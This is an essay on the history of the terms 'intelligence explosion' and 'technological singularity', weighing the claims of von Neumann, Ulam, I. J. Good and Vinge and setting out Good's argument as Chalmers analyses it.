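# Who First Described the Intelligence Explosion and the Technological Singularity

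## The two terms and the argument behind them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines design ever better machines and far surpass human intelligence. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which intelligence greater than ours, in machines or in enhanced people, makes events unpredictable to us. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

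I. J. Good, a British statistician, introduced the term "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought "technological singularity" into wide use. Histories of AI often go back further, to the mathematician John von Neumann, because his friend Stanislaw Ulam described, in an obituary of von Neumann, a conversation about an approaching "singularity". Later writers usually get the credit for two related phrases. "Seed AI" means a program that can understand and improve its own design, and that its makers expect to grow into a much more capable system. "Recursive self-improvement" means that a system improves itself or its successor, and each gain makes it better at achieving the next.

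Credit is hard to assign from a list of names alone, because the first person to use a term may not have been the first to make the argument now associated with it.

### The argument in steps

The argument itself is short. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, got through it in three sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual work. (Good's name for it is an ultraintelligent machine.)
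2. Designing machines is itself intellectual work.
3. So this machine is a better designer than any person. Since people designed it, it can design something better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, which can design a better one still.
5. If every machine in turn does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows, and people fall far behind.

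The philosopher David Chalmers made the second half of step 3 explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). If a machine is better than people at design, it can make something more intelligent than the best machine people can make. Since people can make the first machine, what it makes can be more intelligent than it is.

Step 2 is easy to overlook, but it matters most for deciding who came first. Someone who predicts machines cleverer than people has only step 1, which was a fairly common idea in fiction. In step 2, those machines use their intelligence to design machines. Without that step, there is no reason for the series to continue past the first machine.

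Chalmers also put the argument in a form suited to mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first machine of greater than human intelligence, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is one created by AIₙ that is more intelligent than it by at least δ. If every AIₙ can create such a successor and nothing stops it, the series eventually reaches superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as a level at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as things that might stop the series.

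The weak point is the claim that every machine can create such a successor. It rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if there is a ceiling on intelligence, if very intelligent systems are no better at design, or if returns diminish. In his illustration of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the total gain would be about 21%, so the machines would keep improving without an explosion.

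Chalmers answers that the thesis only has to hold for long enough to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence (his example of a threshold) and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough. This fairly answers the objection that no process goes on forever. It is a much weaker reply to the objection that returns start to shrink early, and the five steps don't establish when that happens.

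Another objection is that there may be no single quantity called intelligence to compare between a person and a machine. Chalmers thinks the argument works without one. It needs some capacity G, perhaps programming ability, such that more of G brings proportionately more ability to build systems with G. It also needs some other capacity that people care about and that rises with G. On this version, there might be an explosion in scientific ability but not in, say, happiness. The series also need not begin at the human level, since a much less intelligent system would be enough if it could improve itself or design better successors. Chalmers adds that, in practice, humans are the clearest example of a system that can do this.

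### What "explosion" and "singularity" each claim

The five steps put the machines in order but give no dates, and an example shows how much the dates matter. Suppose the starting machine has an ability of 1 and each generation doubles it. On a steady schedule, each generation takes two years to produce. On a shrinking schedule, the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

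| Generation | Ability | Finished on the steady schedule | Finished on the shrinking schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | after 2 years | after 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | after 4 years | after 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | after 6 years | after 3.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | after 20 years | about 34 hours short of 4 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | after 40 years | about 2 minutes short of 4 years |

On the steady schedule, ability after *t* years is 2 to the power *t*/2. This exponential growth makes ability enormous, but it is finite on any date, and no date on the curve is special.

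On the shrinking schedule, the waiting times add up as 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on. That sum approaches 4 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. When each generation is finished, ability is 4/(4 − *t*), which has no value at *t* = 4 because the denominator is zero. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where a function is undefined or not well-behaved.

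Both schedules satisfy Good's argument, so both count as intelligence explosions. Only the shrinking one contains a singularity in the strict sense, and it needs an extra premise to explain why the waiting times shrink. The usual premise is that the designers get faster. Suppose they are programs, and each job they finish doubles the speed of their hardware. A job that feels to them like two years' work then takes one calendar year after the first doubling and six months after the second. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces it to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He also quotes a shorter 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI.

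Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent, since machines could get smarter without getting faster, or the reverse. In his example combining the two, each machine builds a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent within two years of its own subjective time. Infinitely many generations then fit into four calendar years.

Chalmers does not believe in the infinity, since the known laws of physics rule it out. On the table's shrinking schedule, the twenty-first generation would have to be designed and manufactured in about one minute, and the schedule must break down well before that. He still accepts the weaker claim that speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human range in a relatively short time.

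"Singularity" has a third meaning that doesn't involve infinity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used it for a point where "our models must be discarded". Prediction can fail in this way as easily on the steady schedule as on the shrinking one, because it only takes a machine that outthinks the forecaster, and the first generation could do that. Vinge describes the change as "an exponential runaway", which, taken literally, is the curve with no singular point. The mathematical singularity in the worked example is predictable, because anyone who knows the schedule can work out on the first day that it falls at the end of year four.

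People disagree about how completely prediction would fail. In an online debate on Vinge's idea, preserved as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor pointed out that much simpler creatures predict the human behaviour that matters to them well enough to live off us. People might likewise be able to draw some simple conclusions about minds far above their own.

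Chalmers similarly distinguishes a loose sense (faster and faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and what he calls the core sense, which is Good's explosion. He uses "singularity" in the core sense throughout his paper. That is reasonable for a philosopher examining one argument but awkward for a historian, because it makes whoever introduced the word look like the source of an argument that may have come from someone else.

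### Kinds of credit and grades of evidence

It helps to keep three kinds of credit apart: coinage, statement and influence.

Coinage is the first use of a word. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) credited the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt with coining the name "perceptron" for a machine that learns to sort patterns, listing "the invention of the name" among his contributions.

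Credit for statement goes to whoever first sets out an argument or theory, under any name. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts have this credit for the logical model of the nerve cell in their 1943 paper.

A writer has influence when later writers draw on their work. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, wrote that a paper by the French mathematician Émile Borel led von Neumann to the ideas that grew into the theory of games. Borel influenced von Neumann, but the results were von Neumann's own.

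Publishing first does not establish influence, because the work may go unread. Chalmers thinks something like this happened to Good, whose article he calls "largely unappreciated at the time". The evidence for influence is citation, or a later writer's own account of what they had read.

The evidence for any of these credits also comes in grades. From strongest to weakest:

- Own text: the person's own dated writing. Von Neumann's early paper on ordinal numbers opens by announcing that its aim is to make Cantor's idea precise, so nobody has to guess what he was after.
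- Witness report: an account by someone who was present, written down by that person and not by the one credited. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told Good that the McCulloch–Pitts model rested on Wiener's own unpublished work, and Good put the remark in print.
- Later recollection: an account from memory, years after the event. A former classmate named Fellner described von Neumann's schooldays in a letter that Ulam used for the obituary, some four decades on.
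- Inference from resemblance: credit on the ground that two ideas look alike or that two people knew each other. Good found the theory that each brain cell serves in many different assemblies "highly analogous" to a method of punching index cards, in which each hole serves many index terms. The likeness is real, and it does not show that either idea came from the other.

In the Wiener example, Good is a witness whose sentence is decent evidence that Wiener made the claim, but no evidence that the claim was true, since Good had not watched McCulloch and Pitts at work. The grades can also overlap. A witness who writes down a conversation years later is producing a recollection too, and readers of the obituary get Fellner's memories only through Ulam. A person's own writing counts as own text for what they thought when they wrote it, but as recollection for what they thought twenty years earlier.

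### The documents and their dates

Several of the texts are older than their printed dates. Good's 1959 IBM report is based on a lecture he gave on 17 December 1958. He finished a first draft of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) in April 1963, working from talks from October 1962 and January 1963, and amended it slightly in May 1964. Virginia Tech's catalogue lists the published version in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Where Good introduces the explosion, he cites three of his earlier pieces: a 1951 book review, the IBM report, and Good (1962), a chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence.

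Ulam wrote the first draft of his obituary of von Neumann in haste for a deadline, and he and Robert Oppenheimer discussed it in letters of 30 December 1957 and 9 January 1958 (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Oppenheimer, who directed the Institute for Advanced Study, where von Neumann had been a professor, replied that he would not change a word. The journal's editors received the article on 8 February 1958, exactly a year after von Neumann's death.

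In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his nonfiction, Vinge describes a January 1983 magazine piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". His famous essay on the Singularity came ten years later, for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored.

| Date | Writer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | I. J. Good | Review of a book by D. R. Hartree, *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* |
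| 1957–58 | Stanislaw Ulam | Obituary of John von Neumann for the American Mathematical Society: draft of December 1957, article of 1958 |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, IBM research report of 2 June |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", in the collection *The Scientist Speculates* |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* |
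| 1983 | Vernor Vinge | "First Word", opinion piece in *Omni* magazine, January |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | *The Coming Technological Singularity*, symposium paper of 30–31 March |
| About 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Online writings on "seed AI" and "recursive self-improvement" |

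## Von Neumann's "singularity" as Ulam reported it

The case for von Neumann as the first to speak of a technological singularity rests on one sentence in Ulam's obituary of him. Ulam was a Polish-born mathematician who first came to the United States in 1935, at von Neumann's invitation, and later worked with him at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

Popular accounts make Ulam's report sound more definite than it is. According to Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, von Neumann "first spoke of a looming event horizon in human history" in the 1950s. An article in *Forbes* printed Ulam's words as a quotation from von Neumann and dated them 1958. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, noticed that von Neumann had died in 1957 and explained that the words were Ulam's paraphrase. Calling them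 a paraphrase still assumes that von Neumann said something of the kind, which needs checking.

### The draft and the printed text

At the end of December 1957, Ulam sent Oppenheimer a hasty draft of his article and asked for comments, "especially what to omit or add". Oppenheimer replied in a few lines that he would not change a word. He thanked Ulam, praised the article and said he liked its alternation between the intimate and the formal.

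The singularity sentence is on page 8 of the draft, so these letters establish that Ulam wrote it within a year of von Neumann's death and showed it to Oppenheimer, who had known von Neumann well. Oppenheimer had asked von Neumann to Los Alamos as a consultant in 1943 and was later director of the institute where von Neumann worked. He had an open invitation to say so if the passage struck him as out of character.

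Oppenheimer's reply is not evidence that the conversation took place. He doesn't mention the passage or say that he ever heard von Neumann talk this way. His friendly note was about the whole draft, which ran to more than fifty typed pages, so it doesn't confirm any one sentence. Ulam also hadn't named a speaker, so Oppenheimer had nothing to contradict.

Ulam later revised the text around the singularity sentence but left the sentence itself unchanged. In the paragraph before it, he replaced "powers of divination" with "powers of intuition", and a few lines after it, he added an anecdote about a trip past Civil War battlefields. Haste therefore doesn't explain the sentence's wording. If he had wanted to present it as a quotation, he had forty days to add quotation marks before the article reached the editors.

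### One conversation

In print, the sentence is on page 5, in a passage about von Neumann's character and conversation. The paragraph begins with his view that mathematicians judge their work partly by aesthetic standards. Ulam then says that von Neumann "once expressed an apprehension" that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and he puts the remark in quotation marks: "The interests of humanity may change, the present curiosities in science may cease". Von Neumann added that entirely different things might occupy people's minds.

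Ulam's next sentence describes a conversation with von Neumann without using quotation marks. It opens with "One conversation centered on" and names two subjects, the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and, alongside it, "changes in the mode of human life". This progress, Ulam writes, "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", and past that point human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue". The paragraph ends there, and Ulam turns to von Neumann's sense of humour.

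Ulam gives no place, date or speaker for the conversation, so the popular dating to the 1950s can't come from him. The two men met in 1935 and von Neumann died in February 1957, so it could have taken place at any time between those dates. Ulam also doesn't mention intelligent machines. The sentence about the singularity follows a worry that people will lose interest in science, and it concerns technology and ways of living. Vinge, who quoted the sentence in 1993, also thought it was about ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

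Ulam's sentence about the singularity lacks the markers he uses elsewhere in the obituary to attribute words or ideas to von Neumann. When he remembers von Neumann's words, he quotes them and sets the scene. For example, after the two had outlined a calculation for a thermonuclear reaction, von Neumann "turned to me and said" that it would probably take more arithmetical steps than the human race had performed so far. When Ulam remembers only the gist, he uses phrases like "his belief that" or "he told me that".

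Ulam's use of the present tense, though, is not good evidence against von Neumann's authorship. Ulam writes that the progress "gives" this appearance, and since reported speech in English usually moves into the past tense, this might suggest that he was adding a comment of his own. But a few paragraphs earlier, he also uses the present tense to report von Neumann's belief that mathematical powers "decline after the age of about 26".

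The text also supplies a fair case for crediting von Neumann. It is an obituary, and the surrounding paragraphs are about how he talked and what he thought, so a reader naturally assumes that he took part in the conversation and probably led it. Ulam names his informants when he relies on other people, crediting Fellner for the schooldays, Admiral Strauss for von Neumann's work on the Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicist Edward Teller for von Neumann's arrival at Los Alamos. He names nobody for this conversation, so he was probably there himself.

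The best evidence is in the next paragraph, where Ulam says that von Neumann could make illuminating, often ironical comments "on historical or social phenomena with a mathematician's formulation". Calling a turning point in history an essential singularity is that kind of comment.

Ulam says only what the conversation was about, so either man could have supplied the image. Even von Neumann's agreement wouldn't settle who did, since Ulam told the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota in a 1974 conversation that von Neumann "tended to tell people what they wanted to hear" (*Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*).

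### Two images from complex analysis

"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. At some singularities, a function breaks down in an orderly way. On the shrinking schedule, for example, ability grows without limit as the end of year four approaches, and mathematicians call such a point a pole. Near an essential singularity, a function follows no such pattern.

The standard example is the function e^(1/*z*) near *z* = 0, where *z* is a complex number, a point on a plane instead of a line. Three points at the same distance from zero give completely different results:

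| Position of *z* | Size of e^(1/*z*) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to the right of zero | about 22,026 |
| 0.1 to the left of zero | about 0.000045 |
| 0.1 directly above zero | exactly 1 |

Picard's theorem states that, inside any circle around an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely many times, with at most one exception, which is zero in this example. Knowing that you are close to the point therefore doesn't tell you what value to expect.

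Taken literally, "essential" adds unpredictability but doesn't imply runaway growth. That is closer to Vinge's later meaning than to the speed explosion, in which the singular point is a pole. Ulam may not have meant this much by one adjective in an obituary, but he was writing for mathematicians, who would have recognised the term.

Ulam borrowed from complex analysis again on the next page, where he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined. For example, the sum 1 + *z* + *z*² + *z*³ and so on has a finite value only when the absolute value of *z* is less than 1, and there it equals 1/(1 − *z*). At *z* = 3 the sum has no finite value, but the formula gives −½. The function's values in the original region determine its values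 outside it. In the analogy, the known past is the original region and the forecast is the extension.

The method fails at a singularity, such as *z* = 1, where the formula has no value. A mathematician can get to 3 by going around that point on the plane, but a forecaster cannot go around a point in history. He can continue the past into the future only until he reaches a singularity, beyond which affairs "could not continue".

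This suggests that the singularity was Ulam's image, since the analytic continuation clearly is. He wrote "analytic prolongation" in the draft, which is closer to the French term, and changed it to the usual English "analytic continuation" in print. Some other vocabulary in the singularity sentence is also typical of him. Near the end of the obituary, he writes that von Neumann expected nuclear energy to change society more than any discovery "in the previous history of the race". In his autobiography, *Adventures of a Mathematician*, he marvels that a few scribbles on a blackboard could change "the course of human affairs", a passage included in the quotation collection *John von Neumann*.

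This evidence is only suggestive. Von Neumann knew complex analysis as well as Ulam did, and Ulam might have taken the image from him in that conversation and still had it in mind a page later. Nobody disputes that Ulam wrote the sentence, but his familiar phrases are very weak evidence of who had the thought, because anyone who paraphrases a friend uses their own vocabulary.

### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

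For von Neumann's thoughts about technology there is a better source, because he published them. Von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology?*, written for *Fortune* magazine while he was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the industrial world was approaching a crisis. His reasoning went like this:

1. The industrial revolution made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster, and each improvement strengthened the other two.
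2. People could have used the extra speed to do the same things in less time. They mostly used it to do larger things in the same time, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales.
3. Technology therefore spread over larger and larger areas, and that expansion absorbed the tensions it created.
4. The earth has a fixed size, and by 1955 technology was close to filling it. Nuclear weapons had made every country too small to defend, and control of the climate would affect all countries at once.
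5. Further acceleration had nowhere left to go.

Much of this matches Ulam's sentence.

| Part of Ulam's sentence | In von Neumann's essay |
|---|---|
| Technology makes "ever accelerating progress" | "Technological evolution is still accelerating" |
| The mode of human life changes | Even smaller changes "profoundly transform political and social relationships" |
| History approaches some limit | The limit is "now being reached, or at least closely approached" |
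| Affairs as we know them can't continue | Where the crisis will lead, "nobody can say" |
| "Essential singularity" | No equivalent term |

The third row is a looser match because von Neumann's limit is the size of the earth, which has nothing to do with functions or with time running out. The fourth row is closer. *Of Historical Note*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, reprints the lines in which he warned that such transformations "are not a priori predictable" and that most first guesses about them are wrong.

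The essay's ending is calmer than Ulam's sentence. *Fortune*'s editors aptly introduced von Neumann as a constructive pessimist. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote, and he rejected banning dangerous technologies because useful and harmful ones are too closely connected. He recommended a long series of small, correct decisions instead. He thought humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them. This view is hard to reconcile with a point beyond which human affairs could not continue, though Ulam's qualification, "as we know them", allows for both.

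In the essay, von Neumann wrote that computers with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes were running for long periods with only a few errors a day or week, and that progress in control and communication was "explosive". When the blog Fabius Maximus reprinted the essay in 2018, its editor added "He nailed that!" after this sentence. But the uses von Neumann listed were calculation, accounting, logistics, planning and the control of factories, and he didn't describe machines designing other machines.

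The second step of von Neumann's reasoning is even further from an intelligence explosion, because he assumed that human reaction times and habits would continue to set the pace. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, the waiting times shrink only because people no longer set the pace.

The *Fortune* essay is good evidence that von Neumann held most of the opinion in Ulam's sentence, and that he held it by June 1955. It isn't evidence that he used the word "singularity". The essay and the obituary also aren't fully independent, because Ulam seems to have known the essay. He quotes the phrase "the great globe itself" from one of von Neumann's papers, and the essay opens with those words. When he described the conversation two years later, he may have been remembering the essay as well.

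### Machines that build more complex machines

Von Neumann's work on automata, self-operating machines studied in the abstract, is a stronger reason to connect him with the intelligence explosion. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), a companion article to the obituary, the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote that this work took up a considerable part of von Neumann's last years.

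Von Neumann set out the overall theory in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He wanted to know how complicated a machine has to be before its descendants can evolve. Many people think he wanted to show how a machine could copy itself, but according to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered that trivial, since crystals do it without becoming more complex.

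He started from ordinary manufacturing. A machine that makes something has to include the instructions for the product as well as the equipment to follow them, so it is normally more complicated than what it makes. If that were always true, every generation would be simpler than the one before. Von Neumann called this process "degenerative", in a passage that appears in Quotewise's *John von Neumann*, and pointed out that living organisms do the opposite. His solution has several parts:

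1. A general builder reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from a stock of parts.
2. A copier duplicates descriptions without acting on them.
3. A control unit runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the copied description inside the new machine.
4. If this whole assembly receives a description of itself, it builds a duplicate that carries the same description, and the duplicate can do the same again.
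5. If someone adds the plans for an extra device to the description, the assembly builds a copy of itself with the extra device, and that copy carries the longer description.

With the copier, the assembly reads the description once as instructions and then duplicates it as a plain object. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a full description of itself, which would make it endless.

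In step 5, the offspring is more complicated than its parent. Accidental changes in the description also pass to later generations, so natural selection can act on them. So there is a threshold below which machines can only make simpler machines and above which they can make more complex ones, generation after generation. In the fifth lecture, von Neumann described what could happen above the threshold as "explosive".

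The best evidence in von Neumann's favour is a series of machines, each able to produce a better one, which he described in his own lectures about sixteen years before Good published his argument. *Von Neumann Self-Reproducing Automata*, a page on the AI website You On AI, presents a machine that builds a more capable successor as "the limiting case" of what his design allows.

Von Neumann's machine resembles the one in Good's argument, but it doesn't work out how to improve its successor. It follows a description, and any improvement comes from whoever edited the description or from a lucky accident. In Good's argument, the machine is the designer, and it designs better than people because it is more intelligent. Von Neumann was measuring complexity, and a more complex machine isn't necessarily more intelligent. He also drew no conclusion about people falling behind. In *The General and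 Logical Theory of Automata*, he described his own experience as almost entirely mathematical, and his automata work is likewise a logical theory and contains no forecast.

Ulam gives no support for the idea that the conversation about a singularity was really about self-reproducing machines. He discusses automata thirty pages after the singularity sentence and doesn't refer back to it. He expected the theory to provide a mathematical description of organisms and the nervous system. He also had good reason to mention a connection if there was one, since he told Rota that von Neumann's speculations on automata and the brain, together with his work on computing and hydrodynamics, were the most important things von Neumann did. If von Neumann had told him that machines would bring human affairs as we know them to an end, Ulam would hardly have reduced it to "the progress of technology".

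### How reliable Ulam was

Ulam was a very close friend of von Neumann. "I don't think he knew anybody more intimately and vice versa", Ulam said in 1974. He was also writing soon after von Neumann's death, for readers who had known them both. But some of his reports can be compared with other records, and he was more accurate about the substance of von Neumann's thinking than about the details.

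One of these is his summary of the paper that contains the phrase "the great globe itself". Ulam says that von Neumann imagined using "vast nuclear sources of energy" to change the circulation of the atmosphere. If the paper is the *Fortune* essay, as it seems to be, Ulam was right that it discussed deliberate climate control but wrong about the method, even though the essay was in print. Von Neumann proposed spreading microscopic layers of coloured matter on ice, or in the air above it, to melt the ice at a cost comparable to building a railway system. He stressed how little energy it takes to alter the climate. He noted that the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 released an amount "by no means exorbitant", yet five such eruptions would probably have cooled the world by six degrees.

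Ulam also changed the setting of a remark. In the obituary, he says that von Neumann complained "in one of his last articles" that nobody could have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics. By 1974, Ulam described this, in almost the same words, as something von Neumann "admitted to me". Von Neumann may have both written and said it, but it is at least as likely that Ulam remembered the sentence and forgot where it came from.

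Ulam made mistakes with dates as well. In the 1974 conversation, he said that von Neumann had chaired a missile committee that the president set up after Sputnik. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, eight months after von Neumann's death, and according to Ulam's obituary of him, von Neumann was already chairing the committee in 1954. Ulam made this mistake about sixteen years after the obituary, so it doesn't count heavily against what he wrote in 1957.

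Other recollections don't fill the gap. The mathematician Salomon Bochner's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, *John von Neumann* (1958), mentions von Neumann's love of history and remarkable memory but no singularity. That omission means little, because most of the memoir is about mathematics. Ulam's silence in 1974 is a bit more telling. When Rota repeatedly asked him about von Neumann's personality and how his mind worked, Ulam talked about restaurants, puns, clothes, the hydrogen bomb, and how sad it was that von Neumann hadn't lived to see computers revolutionise everything. He reused phrases from the obituary but didn't mention the singularity. If he had thought of it as one of his friend's memorable ideas, he had an obvious chance to mention it when he talked about computers.

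It is reasonable to believe that the two men discussed accelerating technology and a coming break in history, since von Neumann had published much the same opinion. It is less certain that von Neumann used the words "essential singularity", because Ulam tended to alter details of this sort and never claimed that the words were von Neumann's. The first known written use of "singularity" in this sense is Ulam's, from December 1957. Von Neumann may have said it to him earlier, but Ulam's sentence is the only evidence of the conversation.

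## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, 1951 to 1965

Good's claim to the intelligence explosion rests on dated versions of the argument that he wrote himself, not on a friend's memory of a conversation. In December 1958 he told an audience that a machine could design a better machine and that an "explosion" would follow. The famous wording comes from his 1965 paper, the last version and the only one most accounts give. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, traces the concept to that paper.

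### The paper behind the famous passage

Good knew computers from their beginnings. According to his CV (Good, 2004), he worked during the war at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, as the main statistician under Alan Turing and two others. He then lectured on mathematics and electronic computing at Manchester University until 1948 and spent the next eleven years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

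Good based his 1965 paper on talks he gave at a conference on "biocommunications" at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and at a meeting of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, in January 1963.

Catalogues give different publication dates for *Advances in Computers, Volume 6*, the book containing Good's paper. The computer science database dblp gives 1965, as does the copyright line in Virginia Tech's record of a later reprint. Elsevier's online shop gives 1 January 1966, which may be only a default date for an old book. The difference doesn't affect the history of the idea, because Good had finished his revisions by May 1964.

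The date of the phrase "intelligence explosion" is slightly less certain. The IEEE printed a version of the January talk in 1963 as "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence". If the phrase appears in it, Good coined it in print two years earlier than people think. But when he introduces the explosion in the 1965 paper, he cites three of his other pieces and not this one, which is weak evidence that he hadn't discussed the explosion there.

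Most of the 58-page paper is about how a brain or a machine might store meanings, and very little is about the intelligence explosion. Good modified a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who thought the brain represents a concept by an assembly of cells that fire together. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits that worked in a similar way, and to learn from reward and punishment, rather like a child.

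The famous passage comes in a short section on what such a machine would be worth. Good raised the question because he thought that simulating every neuron of a human brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. To estimate the benefit, he borrowed the economist C. F. Carter's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or about £100 million. On those figures, spending that much would break even if the chance of success were one in a billion.

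The sum is half a joke, but it explains the paper's opening line, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good also saw that the result could be negative. He wrote that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant.

### What the usual quotation leaves out

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argues that because such a machine could design even better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

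James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, noticed that people often drop this last condition. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from that book, he restores it and takes it to mean that Good didn't expect people to work out for themselves how to control the machine. That seems right, but the condition applies only to the claim about the last invention. Good says the explosion will happen whether or not the machine is docile.

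But Barrat's own quotation leaves out, without marking the cut, a bracket after the words "left far behind" in which Good told readers to see, for example, references 22, 34 and 44. These are his 1951 review, the IBM report and the 1962 chapter, so Good was telling readers that he had made the point before. Special Collections at Virginia Tech, the library department that holds Good's papers, includes the condition on control when it quotes the passage but also omits the bracket. People who quote the passage usually stop before his next remark as well, that it is "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction".

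### The review of 1951

Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, reviewed D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, which Hartree had based on lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in 1948. Good mostly goes through the chapters, recommends the book and suggests additions. The speculation takes up one paragraph near the end.

Hartree had an open mind about whether machines would ever "think for themselves", which Good took to mean handling symbols in a useful but unpredictable way. Good pointed out that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, however inconveniently, because the task was to find a suitable programme. The programme would need a source of randomness, and random numbers in the machine's store would do. He said that Turing and others had given the question some attention.

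Good then went further than Hartree. He wrote that a machine that was "so nearly human (or perhaps superhuman)" might become "a modern oracle", and that the point at which a machine went from being a person's intellectual inferior to their superior "would probably be reached if the machine could do its own programming".

That last remark is the closest the review comes to describing an intelligence explosion. The quotation page *Irving John Good* tags it "recursive self-improvement", a phrase from decades later. But a machine that does its own programming might only write the instructions for whatever problem people give it, which in 1951 was slow work for human specialists. That would save labour without making the machine more intelligent. Or it might rewrite the programme that makes it intelligent, and do the next rewrite better as a result. Good doesn't say which he meant. Either way,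 he presents self-programming as the sign that a machine has matched people, and he doesn't mention a second machine, an explosion or anything else that might follow.

Good thought the 1951 review belonged to the history of the idea, since he cited it for the explosion in both his 1962 chapter and his 1965 paper. Those citations are good evidence of how he later saw his own development, but the review doesn't contain the argument. By 1951 he had raised in print the possibility of a superhuman machine and guessed which ability would mark its arrival.

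### The lecture of December 1958

In 1958–59 Good consulted for IBM for a few weeks, working on information retrieval and evaluating Rosenblatt's perceptron. His lecture at the company's research laboratory on 17 December 1958 was mostly about perceptrons and brains, but on the last page of text in the printed version he discussed what would happen if the work succeeded.

Good told the audience that once a machine was "good enough", perhaps at a cost of $100 million, people could put it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur", he said. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He said that whether the result was Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

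In his next paragraph, Good explains why he expected things to move quickly. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, people would not have a long period to get used to mediocre machines, because those machines would not be worth having. The first useful machine would already be near the critical size, so a great many exceedingly good ones would follow very soon. "Critical size" next to "explosion" sounds like a nuclear chain reaction, where little happens below a certain mass, though Good doesn't make the comparison himself.

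Good therefore concluded that programs simulating intelligence on ordinary computers were especially important, because they would be useful before anyone reached the critical size. That would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This is a surprisingly modern argument for a lecture about perceptrons. People who quote Good seldom mention it, perhaps because he dropped it from the passage that became famous.

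Good thought it more likely than not that a really useful artificial brain would be built within a century. If so, he guessed that it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988, with 1978 in the middle. He saw the number of neurons in the human cortex as a reason for doubt. He was more optimistic because he expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and because he thought engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution is wasteful and blind.

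Earlier in the lecture, Good defined learning in a way that also bears on self-improvement. In his definition, an organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if experience leads it to change the procedure in ways that tend to improve it. The method for making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called a procedure of type II. Learning of type II means improving that method, and higher types are defined in the same way. For example, a draughts program that adjusts its judgement of positions after each game is learning. If it also gets better at making the adjustments, it is doing type II learning.

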